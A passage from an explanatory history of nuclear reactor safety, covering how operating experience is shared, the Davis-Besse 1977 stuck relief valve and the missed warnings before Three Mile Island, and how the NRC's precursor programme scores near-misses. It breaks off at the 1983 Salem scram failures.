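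After evaluating a plant, INPO rates it from 1, the best, to 5. It tells the company's chief executive the rating and shares it with the chief executives of the other companies, but does not publish it. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when setting premiums, so a bad rating makes insurance more expensive.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed the limits of a national operators' group. Tests in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor, but nobody corrected the fault at Chernobyl in time. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in Moscow. It adapted INPO's method, sending teams of foreign operators to review plants and sharing event reports among its members.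 After Fukushima, it agreed to review every plant at least once every four years, instead of about every six. WANO cannot shut a plant, and its reviewers depend on what the host lets them see. Membership did not stop TEPCO's staff from hiding cracks in core shrouds.

Governments have their own channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started it around 1980, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, later joined in running it. National coordinators, usually at the regulator, choose events with lessons for other countries and report their causes and corrections, but no country is required to submit a particular event. Only participants can read the full reports, although the two agencies publish periodic summaries.

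### Confidentiality or publication

INPO's defenders argue that secrecy makes its evaluations useful. They say a shift manager will admit to a visiting colleague that the crew is badly trained, but not if a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer will read it. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it allowed the NRC to withhold INPO event reports from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying such material voluntarily.

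The case for publishing reports is that insiders can all be wrong, and outsiders can't check them if the reports are private. In March 1987, the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change, but people living nearby and the company's shareholders had no way of knowing that. Reports can also remain useful when they are published. LERs are public and name the failed parts, and the NRC built its precursor programme on them.

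The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of information. The case for secrecy is stronger for candid opinions about people and much weaker for information about how a machine behaved. An event at the Beznau plant in Switzerland shows what can go wrong when information about equipment is kept private.

On 20 August 1974, a turbine tripped at a Westinghouse reactor there, and one of its two pilot-operated relief valves stuck open. Steam formed in the coolant pipes and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the water level appeared to rise while the reactor was losing coolant. High-pressure injection started automatically only when both pressure and water level were low, so it did not start for about 12 minutes. The operators had noticed the open valve within two or three minutes and closed the block valve, which ended the leak.

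Westinghouse analysed the event and concluded that the plant had responded as expected. The special inquiry found that, for this reason, nobody sent the report to the American regulator, which learned of the event only after Three Mile Island. Confidentiality nearly kept the details from the public even then, though it had not caused the five-year delay. The Swiss government classed its information as proprietary, and the NRC at first planned to publish only a statement that the Swiss had approved. The statement mentioned the stuck valve but left out the misleading water level and the delayed injection. Members of the inquiry and others objected, and the restrictions were lifted. The inquiry still warned that foreign governments might refuse to share such reports if they could not rely on the NRC to keep them private.

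## Passing a warning on: Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island

When a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the crew took more than 20 minutes to close the block valve, compared with about three minutes at Beznau. Before then, they turned off the pumps that were replacing the lost water. Engineers at the manufacturer and the regulator recognized that this mistake was dangerous, and several of them said so in writing. But nobody had sent Three Mile Island the correct instruction by the time the same sequence began there on 28 March 1979.

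### The night of 24 September 1977

Davis-Besse, on the shore of Lake Erie, had received its operating licence that April and was still going through start-up tests. Babcock & Wilcox had designed its reactor, which was similar to the one at Three Mile Island Unit 2. So far, the core had produced only as much heat as it would in one day at full power. At 9:34 p.m. the reactor was running at 9% power, with the turbine disconnected.

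The fullest account of what followed is in the special inquiry's draft, which Denton released. The plant had a control system that isolated a steam generator if a steam or feedwater pipe broke. Half of this system tripped and cut off feedwater to one of the two steam generators. No one found the cause. The water in that generator boiled down, and after 76 seconds the low level triggered a full trip, which also cut off main feedwater to the other generator. Auxiliary feedwater started, but one pump never reached full speed, so the first generator still got no water.

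With less heat leaving the system, the reactor coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose, so the PORV opened as designed. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Precursor Description and Data*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. At 1 minute 47 seconds an operator saw the pressuriser level rising sharply and scrammed the reactor by hand.

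The pressure then fell to 1,600 pounds per square inch (11 megapascals) at about three minutes, and high-pressure injection started automatically. The signal that started it also sealed the containment, which closed the vent on the tank that collects the PORV's discharge. The tank filled and burst its safety disc. The operators knew the disc had burst but assumed that the PORV had only been a little slow to close. Their indicator for the valve showed whether its control circuit had power, and it wrongly indicated that the valve was shut. A computer was also logging the temperature in the valve's outlet pipe, but its printer was too far behind to be useful.

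At four and a half minutes the pressuriser level, which had been falling since the scram, began to rise. At six minutes the operators stopped the injection pumps. The pressure kept falling, and at seven and a half minutes the coolant began to boil in the pipes. By nine minutes the level was off the top of the scale. By then the crew understood that the coolant was boiling, but didn't know why. They turned off two of the four reactor coolant pumps, because running pumps add heat.

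Little changed for the next 13 minutes. Then an alarm signalled high pressure in the containment. One operator connected it with the burst disc, realised that the PORV was open and closed the block valve. The reactor pressure recovered, the steam in the pipes collapsed and the pressuriser level dropped quickly, so the crew restarted injection. The plant was stable about an hour after the event began. The block valve was closed at about 22 minutes according to the special inquiry, about 20 according to the President's Commission on Three Mile Island and about 25 according to the NRC's event sheet. These times may have been measured from different starting points.

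### Why the level rose while coolant was escaping

The operators had no gauge for the water level above the core. They judged the amount of coolant from the level in the pressuriser, which is a good guide as long as the only steam in the system is the cushion at the top of the pressuriser.

A PORV that sticks open lets this cushion escape, and the pressure of the whole system falls. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure is lower, so the hot water in the pipes eventually starts to boil. At 7 megapascals, a tonne of water takes up about 1.35 cubic metres and a tonne of steam about 27. Each tonne that boils therefore displaces nearly 26 cubic metres of water, much of it into the pressuriser and towards the open valve. This had raised the level at Beznau.

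At Davis-Besse this boiling began after the operators had stopped injection. The special inquiry attributed the earlier rise in level, which the operators had acted on, to the injection pumps. The crew could not tell from the level alone whether the pumps had injected enough water. The pressure gauge was a better guide because the pressure was still falling with the pumps running, which suggested a leak.

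The crew's written instructions conflicted on this point. An emergency procedure required them to throttle injection to maintain the pressuriser level as the pressure fell. An operating procedure required them to keep the pressure high enough to prevent steam from forming in the coolant pipes. Stopping the pumps complied with the emergency procedure but violated the operating procedure. Some of the crew were later amazed that they had relied on the level alone, and attributed this to the confusion in the control room.

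The event did no serious harm, mainly because the Davis-Besse core was producing little decay heat, which gave the crew time to spend 20 minutes finding the leak. Under the decay-heat formula given earlier, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power would produce about 3 megawatts 20 minutes after shutdown if it had run at 9% power for 11 days, or about one full-power day in total. After three months at 97% power, it would produce nearly 40 megawatts. The lower output would boil away about 5 tonnes of water an hour, and the higher about 60.

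### The memos at Babcock & Wilcox

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. In the *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, he testified that he spent two days at the plant and then briefed about 30 colleagues in Lynchburg, Virginia. He was assigned to establish the sequence of events and did not see it as his job to find out why the operators had acted as they did.

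Bert Dunn, who managed the company's emergency core cooling analysis, approached Kelly after the briefing and said he could describe circumstances in which stopping injection like this would have damaged the core. Dunn recalled in a deposition for the President's Commission (1979) that he also told his manager, Don Roy, who agreed that the matter needed attention and left Dunn to pursue it.

On 23 October 1977 Davis-Besse had another event involving high-pressure injection. Kelly went to see the company's simulator instructors, who assured him they taught operators to check pressure and temperature as well as level before stopping the pumps. None of them could explain why the crew had done otherwise. Kelly decided to make sure the company's written guidance matched what the instructors said they taught.

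On 1 November 1977, Kelly sent a memo to seven colleagues, including Dunn and the managers of training and safety analysis. He proposed instructing customers' operators to leave injection running unless the pressure and the level were both rising. He asked the recipients for their thoughts. None replied, and he did not go and ask them.

Only Frank Walters replied. He worked in the department that dealt with customers, then called Nuclear Service. He wrote on 10 November that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. He assumed, as they had been taught, that pressure and water level would move in the same direction during a leak. Walters also objected that leaving the pumps on could overfill the system, which engineers call "going solid". Water would then replace the steam cushion in the pressuriser, and the relief valves would have to discharge water.

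This worry was reasonable. The relief valve at Beznau had stuck because a slug of water hit it and broke its frame. But a damaged valve is a much smaller loss than a damaged core, and Kelly told the commission that overfilling would have had no real consequences, since the water would have kept cooling the core as it passed through.

Kelly thought Walters had misunderstood him, and he dismissed the letter. Walters and the instructors had given him opposite accounts of the training, and the crew at Davis-Besse had behaved as Walters described, but Kelly did not go back to either side to find out who was right.

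He also did not use the company's formal system for getting management to resolve safety concerns. He wasn't sure he had found a safety problem, and he expected Dunn to be a better judge. The licensing department, which ran that system, was not on his distribution list.

Dunn wrote to the head of licensing, James Taylor, on 9 February 1978, warning that the same event at full power, in a core that had been running for longer, could well have uncovered the fuel. In a second memo, on 16 February, he recorded wording agreed with someone in Nuclear Service that would let operators stop injection, after an initial delay, if the coolant was more than 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. This rule directly addressed the problem of the misleading level, because operators would have to check whether the coolant was close to boiling.

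Kelly read the second memo and thought the matter was settled. But the instruction did not go out, because Nuclear Service still had doubts about overfilling. On 3 August 1978 one of its managers, Hallman, put the question in a memo to Bruce Karrasch, who ran Kelly's unit. The question was still unresolved when the accident happened. Dunn testified that he had not seen Hallman's memo before then. About a day after the accident, he moved his own two memos from his files to his desk drawer.

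### Other people who saw the problem

The misleading level was known before 1977. The special inquiry traced this knowledge to a 1971 letter from Belgium to the Atomic Energy Commission about leaks from the top of the pressuriser in a Westinghouse reactor. In an analysis that year, Westinghouse predicted the problem that later delayed injection at Beznau. It also found that operators would have about 50 minutes to start the pumps by hand before core damage began, which is why the Beznau event did not worry the company.

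Westinghouse reported to the commission in 1972 that injection might not start after some small leaks, but it did not specifically say that the level would rise. Its training simulator showed the level slowly falling during such a leak, so operators could practise for a stuck valve without ever seeing the level rise, the symptom most likely to mislead them. Later Westinghouse plants started injection on low pressure alone. The company decided against changing the older plants, again because operators had time to act.

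After the Davis-Besse event, the NRC's regional office sent an inspector, Terry Harpster, who spent about a week reviewing it. He was concerned that the crew had relied entirely on the pressuriser level, but he didn't raise this because his work focused on the plant's physical problems. He also considered whether the event could happen elsewhere and thought it unreasonable to conclude that it could, partly because of the mechanical failures involved. The corrections listed on the NRC's event sheet also concern equipment: installing the missing relay, monitoring the control system for false signals and adding alarms. The control system was unique to Davis-Besse, but any crew with the same training might have turned off the pumps.

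Carlyle Michelson, who later headed the NRC's operational data office, came to the problem through analysis. He was then an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, and had been worried for some time about very small leaks in Babcock & Wilcox reactors. He argued, among other things, that the pressuriser level could mislead operators during such a leak. In the autumn of 1977 he gave a handwritten draft to a friend, Jesse Ebersole, who sat on the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Michelson was a consultant to the committee but did not formally submit the draft to it.

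Ebersole used the draft to write a question about Pebble Springs, a proposed plant in Oregon, and passed it on to Sanford Israel of the NRC staff. Israel prepared a note that his branch chief, Thomas Novak, signed on 10 January 1978. The note urged reviewers to check that operators of future plants would have adequate guidance on stopping injection, but it did nothing for reactors already running.

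The special inquiry called Michelson and Ebersole "painfully naive" for expecting more than a cursory review of a handwritten draft. That seems harsh, since the draft contributed to Novak's note within a few months. But because the draft was passed on informally, nobody had a duty to reply, and Ebersole did not follow it up.

TVA sent Michelson's analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978 and did not get a technical answer until January 1979. According to the special inquiry, the company believed that earlier analyses had covered his points and spent most of its effort explaining why they were not significant. Michelson's report should have strengthened Dunn's case on the pressuriser level. But Kelly and Dunn mistakenly believed that the new guidance proposed in Dunn's memos had gone out, so the company thought it had already solved the problem and had a reason to set that part of the report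 aside.

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC each had the warning on file, but as far as Dunn knew, the company never formally told the NRC that his concern applied to all its reactors. Taylor, the head of licensing, later phoned Dunn about Novak's similar concern and told him not to feel too lonely.

There were other chances to pass the warning on. On 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident, the PORV at Three Mile Island Unit 2 opened after a loss of control power and let coolant escape. An NRC regional official reported this to headquarters. That same month, Rancho Seco, in California, lost power to some of its instruments. Babcock & Wilcox then sent guidance to its representatives at every customer's plant except Three Mile Island, explaining that pressuriser level and coolant pressure together showed that the system was full.

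James Creswell, an NRC inspector for Davis-Besse, got closest to people with the power to act. On 8 January 1979 he submitted six concerns through official channels, for review by a board that ruled on reactor licences. In March he took some of them in person to two NRC commissioners, Bradford and Ahearne, before the accident later that month.

### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

The feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island Unit 2 began to trip 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, while the unit was at 97% power, according to the President's Commission in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Most of the comparison below comes from Kelly's testimony.

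| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 9% | 97% |
| First fault | False signal cut off feedwater | Feedwater pumps tripped |
| PORV | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Pressuriser | Level rose while pressure fell | Level rose while pressure fell |
| High-pressure injection | Operators cut it back | Operators cut it back |
| Block valve closed | After 20 to 25 minutes | After more than two hours |
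| Reactor coolant pumps | Two of four kept running | Operators stopped all four |
| Result | No serious consequences | Part of the core melted |

Kelly said the significant differences were the delay in closing the block valve and the stopping of the pumps. The pumps mattered because even a mixture of water and steam can carry heat away from the fuel if it keeps moving. The difference in power probably mattered at least as much, because it left the Three Mile Island crew far less time to recover from the same mistake.

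### Whether the instruction would have prevented the accident

If the crew at Three Mile Island had left injection running, the core would probably have survived. Dunn testified that steam would then have filled only 5 to 10% of the coolant system's volume. He expected much milder consequences if the operators had still closed the block valve when they did and then cooled the plant down in an orderly way. Dunn was defending his own memos, but the President's Commission also concluded that keeping the emergency cooling on would have reduced the accident to a relatively insignificant incident.

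The instruction was ready for use before the accident. Within about a week of the accident, the NRC issued Bulletin 79-05A. According to Dunn, its advice on injection was largely the same as the advice Babcock & Wilcox had received 13 months earlier in his memo of 16 February 1978.

Sending the warning out might not have been enough. Davis-Besse already had a procedure that told operators to keep the coolant from boiling, and the crew broke it while dealing with many alarms. A letter from the manufacturer could have been filed beside the older instruction to control the level. To change what operators did, the company would have had to withdraw the conflicting instruction and let crews practise on a simulator that showed the level rising during a leak. It probably could have done both in the thirteen months available.

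The operators' defenders say the crew at Three Mile Island did what they had been trained to do. Walters had said the same about the Davis-Besse operators, and the emergency procedure there supports him, although the simulator instructors disagreed. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors of eight investigations, found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment failures, inadequate training, poor design and poor procedures. If the operators turned off the pumps because of their training, the missing instruction matters more, because better training would probably have changed what they did. Another instruction might have made little difference to a crew that ignored its training.

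GAO also found that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given its strategy for licensing reactors, which concentrated on large pipe breaks. Yet the NRC's own Reactor Safety Study had found in 1975 that small leaks were among the largest contributors to the risk from nuclear power. The study's smallest class of leaks covered holes between half an inch and two inches across, and a stuck-open PORV is equivalent to a hole of about one inch.

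## Scoring how close an event came to core damage

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of commercial nuclear plants. A PRA combines the probabilities of individual failures along many possible accident sequences to estimate how often core damage would occur. In 1978 the Lewis committee, which the NRC had appointed to review the study, recommended doing the same analysis on real events. The committee's report, as quoted by the NRC, called for "potentially significant sequences and precursors" to be analysed as they appeared, with peer review of the results.

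In a letter to a congressman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) reported that pumps driven by steam turbines had generally failed 10 to 100 times as often as the study assumed. The NRC's staff thought the newer failure data might roughly triple their estimate of the probability of a core melt.

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in the summer of 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. For the first report, analysts reviewed about 19,400 licensee event reports (LERs) from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. They used event trees, branching diagrams that start from a disturbance, such as a loss of main feedwater, and split at each safety function according to whether it works. Each path ends with the core either safe or damaged. At first, analysts used one standard set of trees for all pressurised-water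 reactors and another for all boiling-water reactors. According to Sattison, they began using plant-specific models when analysing events from 1994, when 75 models covered more than 100 reactors.

### The two formulas

Analysts use one of two measures, depending on whether the plant had an initiating event. For a degraded condition, they calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP):

ΔCDP ≈ (F₁ − F₀) × T

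F₀ is the plant's usual core damage frequency per year, F₁ is the frequency with the faulty equipment out of action, and T is the duration in years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fault raises the frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year for 90 days:

(0.00005 − 0.00001) × 90/365 ≈ 0.00001

The fault has added about 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. T is the whole time the equipment could not have done its job, including the time before anyone noticed. If a diesel generator fails a monthly test, for example, analysts may have to treat it as broken since the last successful test. A modest fault that stays hidden for a year can therefore score higher than a serious one that lasts a few days.

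For an initiating event, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP). This is the probability that core damage would have followed, given the initiating event and the failures that did occur. They set the probability of everything that actually went wrong to 1. For each sequence that could still have led to core damage, they multiply together the probabilities of the further failures it would have needed, and then they add up the sequences:

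CCDP = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …)

In another invented example, a plant loses outside power and one of its two diesel generators fails. Core damage would now require the second diesel to fail (0.05), the steam-driven pump to fail (0.1) and the crew to be too late in restoring power (0.2). If this is the only sequence that matters, then

CCDP = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If the first diesel had worked, its own failure probability of 0.05 would also enter the product, and the score would be 1 in 20,000. Both figures assume that the diesels fail independently. If contaminated fuel stopped the first diesel and might be in the second one's tank too, the analyst should use a much higher probability for the second failure. At 0.5, the score rises to 1 in 100.

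The score also depends on how much credit the analyst gives the crew. In the example, the chance of restoring power in time lowers the score by a factor of five. The NRC's analysts first estimate the risk without such recovery actions, then consider whether operators could have used other equipment or repaired what had failed. A licensee can ask for more credit, but it must document that the equipment and procedure existed at the time, operators had trained on them, and there was enough time to use them.

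### Thresholds and colours

The same bands of probability serve two NRC programmes, as its NRC web page on precursors explains.

| ΔCDP or CCDP | Precursor programme | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor | Green |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | White |
| From 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| From 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| From 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | Red |

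The colours come from the Significance Determination Process, in which the NRC rates licensees' mistakes. In September 2025 the NRC issued a typical White finding to the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey for water in a diesel generator's lubricating oil. When a single mistake explains a degraded condition, the precursor programme usually adopts the colour as its own result.

A small change in an assumption can change the colour. The 90-day fault in the first example scores 0.0000099, just inside White, but would have been Yellow if it had lasted 92 days. Preliminary ratings can also change. In 2023 the NRC gave the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina a preliminary Yellow finding over a diesel generator, then lowered it to White a few months later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*.

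The two programmes can also reach different results for the same event. An inspection finding normally covers one mistake at a time, and there is no finding if the licensee did nothing wrong. Precursor analysts assess the combined effect of everything that was out of action, whatever the reason. Suppose one of a plant's two diesels was broken for a month without anyone knowing, and the other was in maintenance for five days of that month. The plant then had no working diesel for those five days. The precursor programme counts them separately only if the maintenance took longer than the plant's model already allows for, which in one of the NRC's examples is about 32 hours in three months.

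For initiating events, the precursor threshold is at least one in a million. It is higher if the plant's own model gives a higher CCDP for a permanent loss of main feedwater and of the condenser, which normally removes the reactor's heat after a trip. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana tripped the reactor and cut outside power to one of its safety-related electrical systems. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1 that July scored 4 in a million and did count. The annual number of precursors therefore includes initiating events judged against thresholds that can differ between plants.

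### From 165 reports to ten precursors

Both events appear in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), which also describes the screening. Licensees issued 165 LERs in 2024. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory checked them against a list of warning signs, including two or more control rods that failed to go in, a loss of outside power, the failure of one train of a safety system, and anything else that in their experience could have led to core damage. They screened out 141 reports and sent on the other 24.

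An analyst can often dismiss such an event without a detailed calculation, by making pessimistic assumptions and showing that the score still falls below the threshold. Sometimes a short duration is enough to reject an event. At Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia, a false signal disabled high-pressure injection for about four hours. The technical specifications allowed 14 days for the repair, so the analyst rejected the event. For events that can't be dismissed so easily, the analyst changes the plant's model to match what happened, calculates the score, adds recovery actions and tests how much the uncertain assumptions affect the result.

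A second analyst and a manager check every result. Since 2024, the licensee has also had 30 days to comment on every preliminary precursor. Before that, the NRC sent licensees only those scored at 1 in 10,000 or higher. The Lewis committee had asked for peer review, and a plant's owner knows it best. But the owner also has an interest in a low score, which is presumably why the NRC requires documents for any extra credit.

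Of the 24 reports, 16 turned out not to describe precursors. The other eight produced nine precursors, because one report concerned a diesel generator that served both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. The tenth precursor was the failure of a diesel generator at Waterford during a 24-hour test. It had no LER and entered the count through an inspection finding. Six of the ten came from faults in diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Nine of the ten scored below 1 in 100,000, and the rating of the Waterford failure was still preliminary.

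The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) from the same day covers the NRC's annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, which includes any significant precursors. The notice lists no event at a commercial power plant for fiscal year 2025, so there was presumably no significant precursor that year.

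### The scores of well-known events

The NRC's list of significant precursors has 57 entries, the most recent from 2002. It leaves out the Three Mile Island accident because that accident damaged the core.

| Event | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, March 1975 | Cable fire disabled the emergency core cooling | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Instruments lost power and the steam generators boiled dry | 0.3 |
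| Davis-Besse, December 1977 | Test showed both auxiliary feedwater pumps were inoperable | 0.03 |
| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Damaged reactor vessel head, with other faults | 0.006 |
| Salem 1, February 1983 | Automatic scram failed | 0.005 |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | PORV stuck open | 0.001 |

For later years, these figures agree at least broadly with the original reports. Sattison's tables count the events that the reports for 1984 to 1997 scored at 0.001 or higher, and the count matches the current list in every year. The figures for the 1970s are harder to verify. The first report's sheet on the stuck valve, the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, has diagrams of the possible sequences but no probability. The NRC also warns that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some events. The difference between 0.3 and 0.4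 therefore means little, though both events were clearly far closer to core damage than nearly everything else on the list.

### Why the rehearsal for Three Mile Island scores so low

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse shares the lowest score on the list with nine other events. The failed pump test at the same plant less than three months later scored thirty times as high, even though nothing had happened to the reactor.

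A conditional core damage probability (CCDP) measures how close one plant came to core damage in one event. At Davis-Besse, low decay heat gave the crew time to find the open valve. A score for that event does not include the chance that another crew would stop injection at full power.

A calculation from February 1980 shows how much the assumptions about the crew matter. Three fellows of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards estimated how often the sequence at Three Mile Island should have occurred in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor:

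- Feedwater disturbances happen about three times a year, and the PORV sticks open in 3% of them, which gives 0.09 a year.
- Half the time, operators have already blocked the PORV, so the probability that it can open is 0.5.
- The probability that the operators stop high-pressure injection is 0.027.
- The probability that they fail to close the block valve in time is 0.125.

0.09 × 0.5 × 0.027 × 0.125 ≈ 0.00015

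That is about once in 6,600 reactor-years. For Davis-Besse, where the crew had more time, the fellows put the probability of failing to close the block valve at 0.001. If that was the only remaining barrier to core damage, the CCDP was also 0.001, the same as the NRC's score, though the NRC may have calculated its figure differently. With the fellows' assumption for Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse event would have scored 0.125, the third highest on the list.

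The fellows got these small numbers by assuming that three people in the control room had to make the same mistake independently. They gave each person a 0.3 chance of wrongly stopping injection, so the chance for all three was 0.3³, or 0.027. The 0.125 is 0.5³ and the 0.001 is 0.1³. But a crew shares its training, its procedures and its misleading water-level gauge, so this is really a common-cause failure with people in place of pumps. If all three always make the same mistake together, the result for Three Mile Island becomes

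0.09 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.007

or once in about 150 reactor-years. The fellows themselves noted that the operators might have been following a faulty procedure. Électricité de France, the French state power company, found an even larger effect. Using the Reactor Safety Study's methods, it calculated a probability of about 3 in 10 million for the Three Mile Island accident, but as much as 6 in 1,000 when operator errors linked the failures.

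When the fellows traced the Davis-Besse event through the study's own event trees, it ended on a path without a core melt, so the trees would have given no warning. The study had modelled a Westinghouse reactor, whereas the PORV in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor opened after any loss of feedwater, even if auxiliary feedwater was working. The committee called the probability assigned to an event sequence in retrospect "ill-defined", because it depends on which other sequences the analyst counts as the same kind of event.

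The low score is therefore defensible for Davis-Besse on that night, but useless as a guide to the danger at other plants. Bert Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox had more usefully asked what the same mistake would do at full power. An analyst could answer that question by scoring the event again under the worst conditions in which any similar plant operates.

### Adding the scores into an accident rate

If the scores are right, their sum estimates the expected number of core damage accidents. Dividing it by the number of reactor-years gives an accident rate. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and their precursor scores add up to 0.2. The estimated rate is 0.2 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per reactor each year. This method is attractive because it uses dozens of events and doesn't require waiting for accidents.

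The first report on accident sequence precursors put the rate of core damage for 1969 to 1979 at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which would mean core damage about every four years in a country with 100 reactors. INPO responded with a critical review. The second report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), summarises the objections. Industry reviewers complained that standard event trees overlooked features of particular plants that would have made some events less serious. Others criticised the lack of an uncertainty estimate, the study's vague purpose, and the mixing of actual statistics with conditional probabilities.

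The industry's objection was fair, since a plant with an additional pump could get the same score as a plant without one. The point about mixing is that analysts used the failures in the event reports to work out how often each safety function failed, then used those probabilities to score the same events. A pump failure could raise the total twice, once as an event itself and again by raising the scores of other events. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards nevertheless commented favourably on the report in 1983.

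For the second report, the programme asked all the affected companies to comment on a draft list of events, and more than 80% replied. The estimated rate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 in 10,000, about 14 times lower than the earlier rate. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures. Those improvements may well have been real, but chance could also explain much of the fall. On the current list, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco together add 0.7 of an accident to the 1970s total, while no event in 1980 or 1981 scores above 0.007. Two years can easily pass without the kind of extreme event that would dominate the total. Robert Bernero, the NRC official who wrote the second report's foreword, urged great caution for this reason.

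The programme's reports for 1984 to 1986 ranked the precursors by score and gave no average accident rate. That was the better use of the data, because an error that affects all the scores alike barely changes their order but does change their sum. The NRC still publishes an annual index of the total risk from precursors, and a few events continue to dominate the total. According to the NRC, two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of it. Sattison also considers it inappropriate to read overall risk trends from the reports, because the selection criteria and models changed so often.

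### What the scores leave out

A score can only include faults that the analyst knows about. Because the reporting rule exempts most single-train failures, an analyst may not learn that two of them overlapped. The NRC partly makes up for this with inspection reports and advice from its regional risk specialists, so a case like the Waterford diesel can still be counted. Analysts also look back no more than a year through a plant's other reports. In the 1970s and 1980s, the programme generally ignored single failures that left a working backup. Later analysis showed that some of these score above one in a million, so the NRC thinks its counts for those decades are too low.

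For 1990, Sattison reports 28 precursors and another 53 events that looked potentially significant but were not scored because they were impractical to analyse or poorly documented. By 1997 the number of these unscored events had fallen to zero.

The NRC's plant models have included earthquakes since the end of 2017 and high winds since 2020, but most still don't include internal fires or floods. This mainly affects the scoring of degraded conditions. If a pump was broken for three months, part of the added risk is that a fire in that time could have disabled its backup. For a plant without a fire model, the analyst has to judge that risk from the licensee's own studies, some of which date from the mid-1990s. The omission matters less when a fire happens, as at Browns Ferry, because the analyst can enter the equipment it destroyed.

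The calculation also leaves out what happens after core damage. A leaking containment makes an accident much worse for people nearby but hardly changes the probability that the fuel will melt, so the leak that TEPCO hid at Fukushima Daiichi would have scored close to zero.

Bad management is even harder to include in the score, because event trees are made of equipment failures and operator actions. For precursors from 2015 to 2024 that were linked to inspection findings, the NRC found that the main underlying problems were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes. Either could weaken many systems in the same plant, yet the score reflects only the equipment known to have been affected. Davis-Besse, which has a single reactor, accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors, including three within twelve weeks in 1977. Each was scored separately, and none of the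 scores reflects the significance of one company having had all seven.

Finally, the score is usually ready only after the decisions it could have informed. To catch up on newer events, the programme skipped those of 1982 and 1983 and did not finish analysing them until 1997, so the Salem event of February 1983 went unscored for about 14 years. The work is much faster now, and the analyst rejected the Waterford transformer fire within 15 weeks. However, an early analysis can miss an overlapping fault that the plant has not yet reported, and the NRC does not redo finished analyses. For urgent cases, the NRC makes a separate, rougher estimate within several days of an event to help decide how large an inspection to carry out.

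## Recognising a failure that can recur: the Salem reactor trips of 1983

At Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey, the automatic scram failed on 22 February 1983. The staff did not notice and restarted the reactor the next day. On 25 February the automatic scram failed again. The precursor programme scored the events years later, but even an immediate score would not have kept the reactor shut down on 23 February, because the staff thought the scram had worked.

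### How the trip breakers work

In this type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Their current flows through two circuit breakers in series. Opening either breaker cuts the current, so the rods drop and shut down the reactor even if the other breaker sticks closed.

Each breaker at Salem had two devices for opening it. In the undervoltage attachment, a coil carrying current holds back a spring-loaded latch. To scram the reactor, the protection system cuts that current, and the latch moves and trips the breaker. The breakers therefore also open if the protection system loses power, but the latch has to move freely after long periods of sitting still. The other device, the shunt trip, is a coil that opens the breaker when it receives current.

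The precursor analysis, NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, explains why the manual trip worked when the automatic one did not. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachments, whereas the operators' switch worked both the undervoltage attachments and the shunt trips. The latches stuck in both breakers on both days, and the shunt trips opened the breakers once an operator acted.

### Two failures in three days

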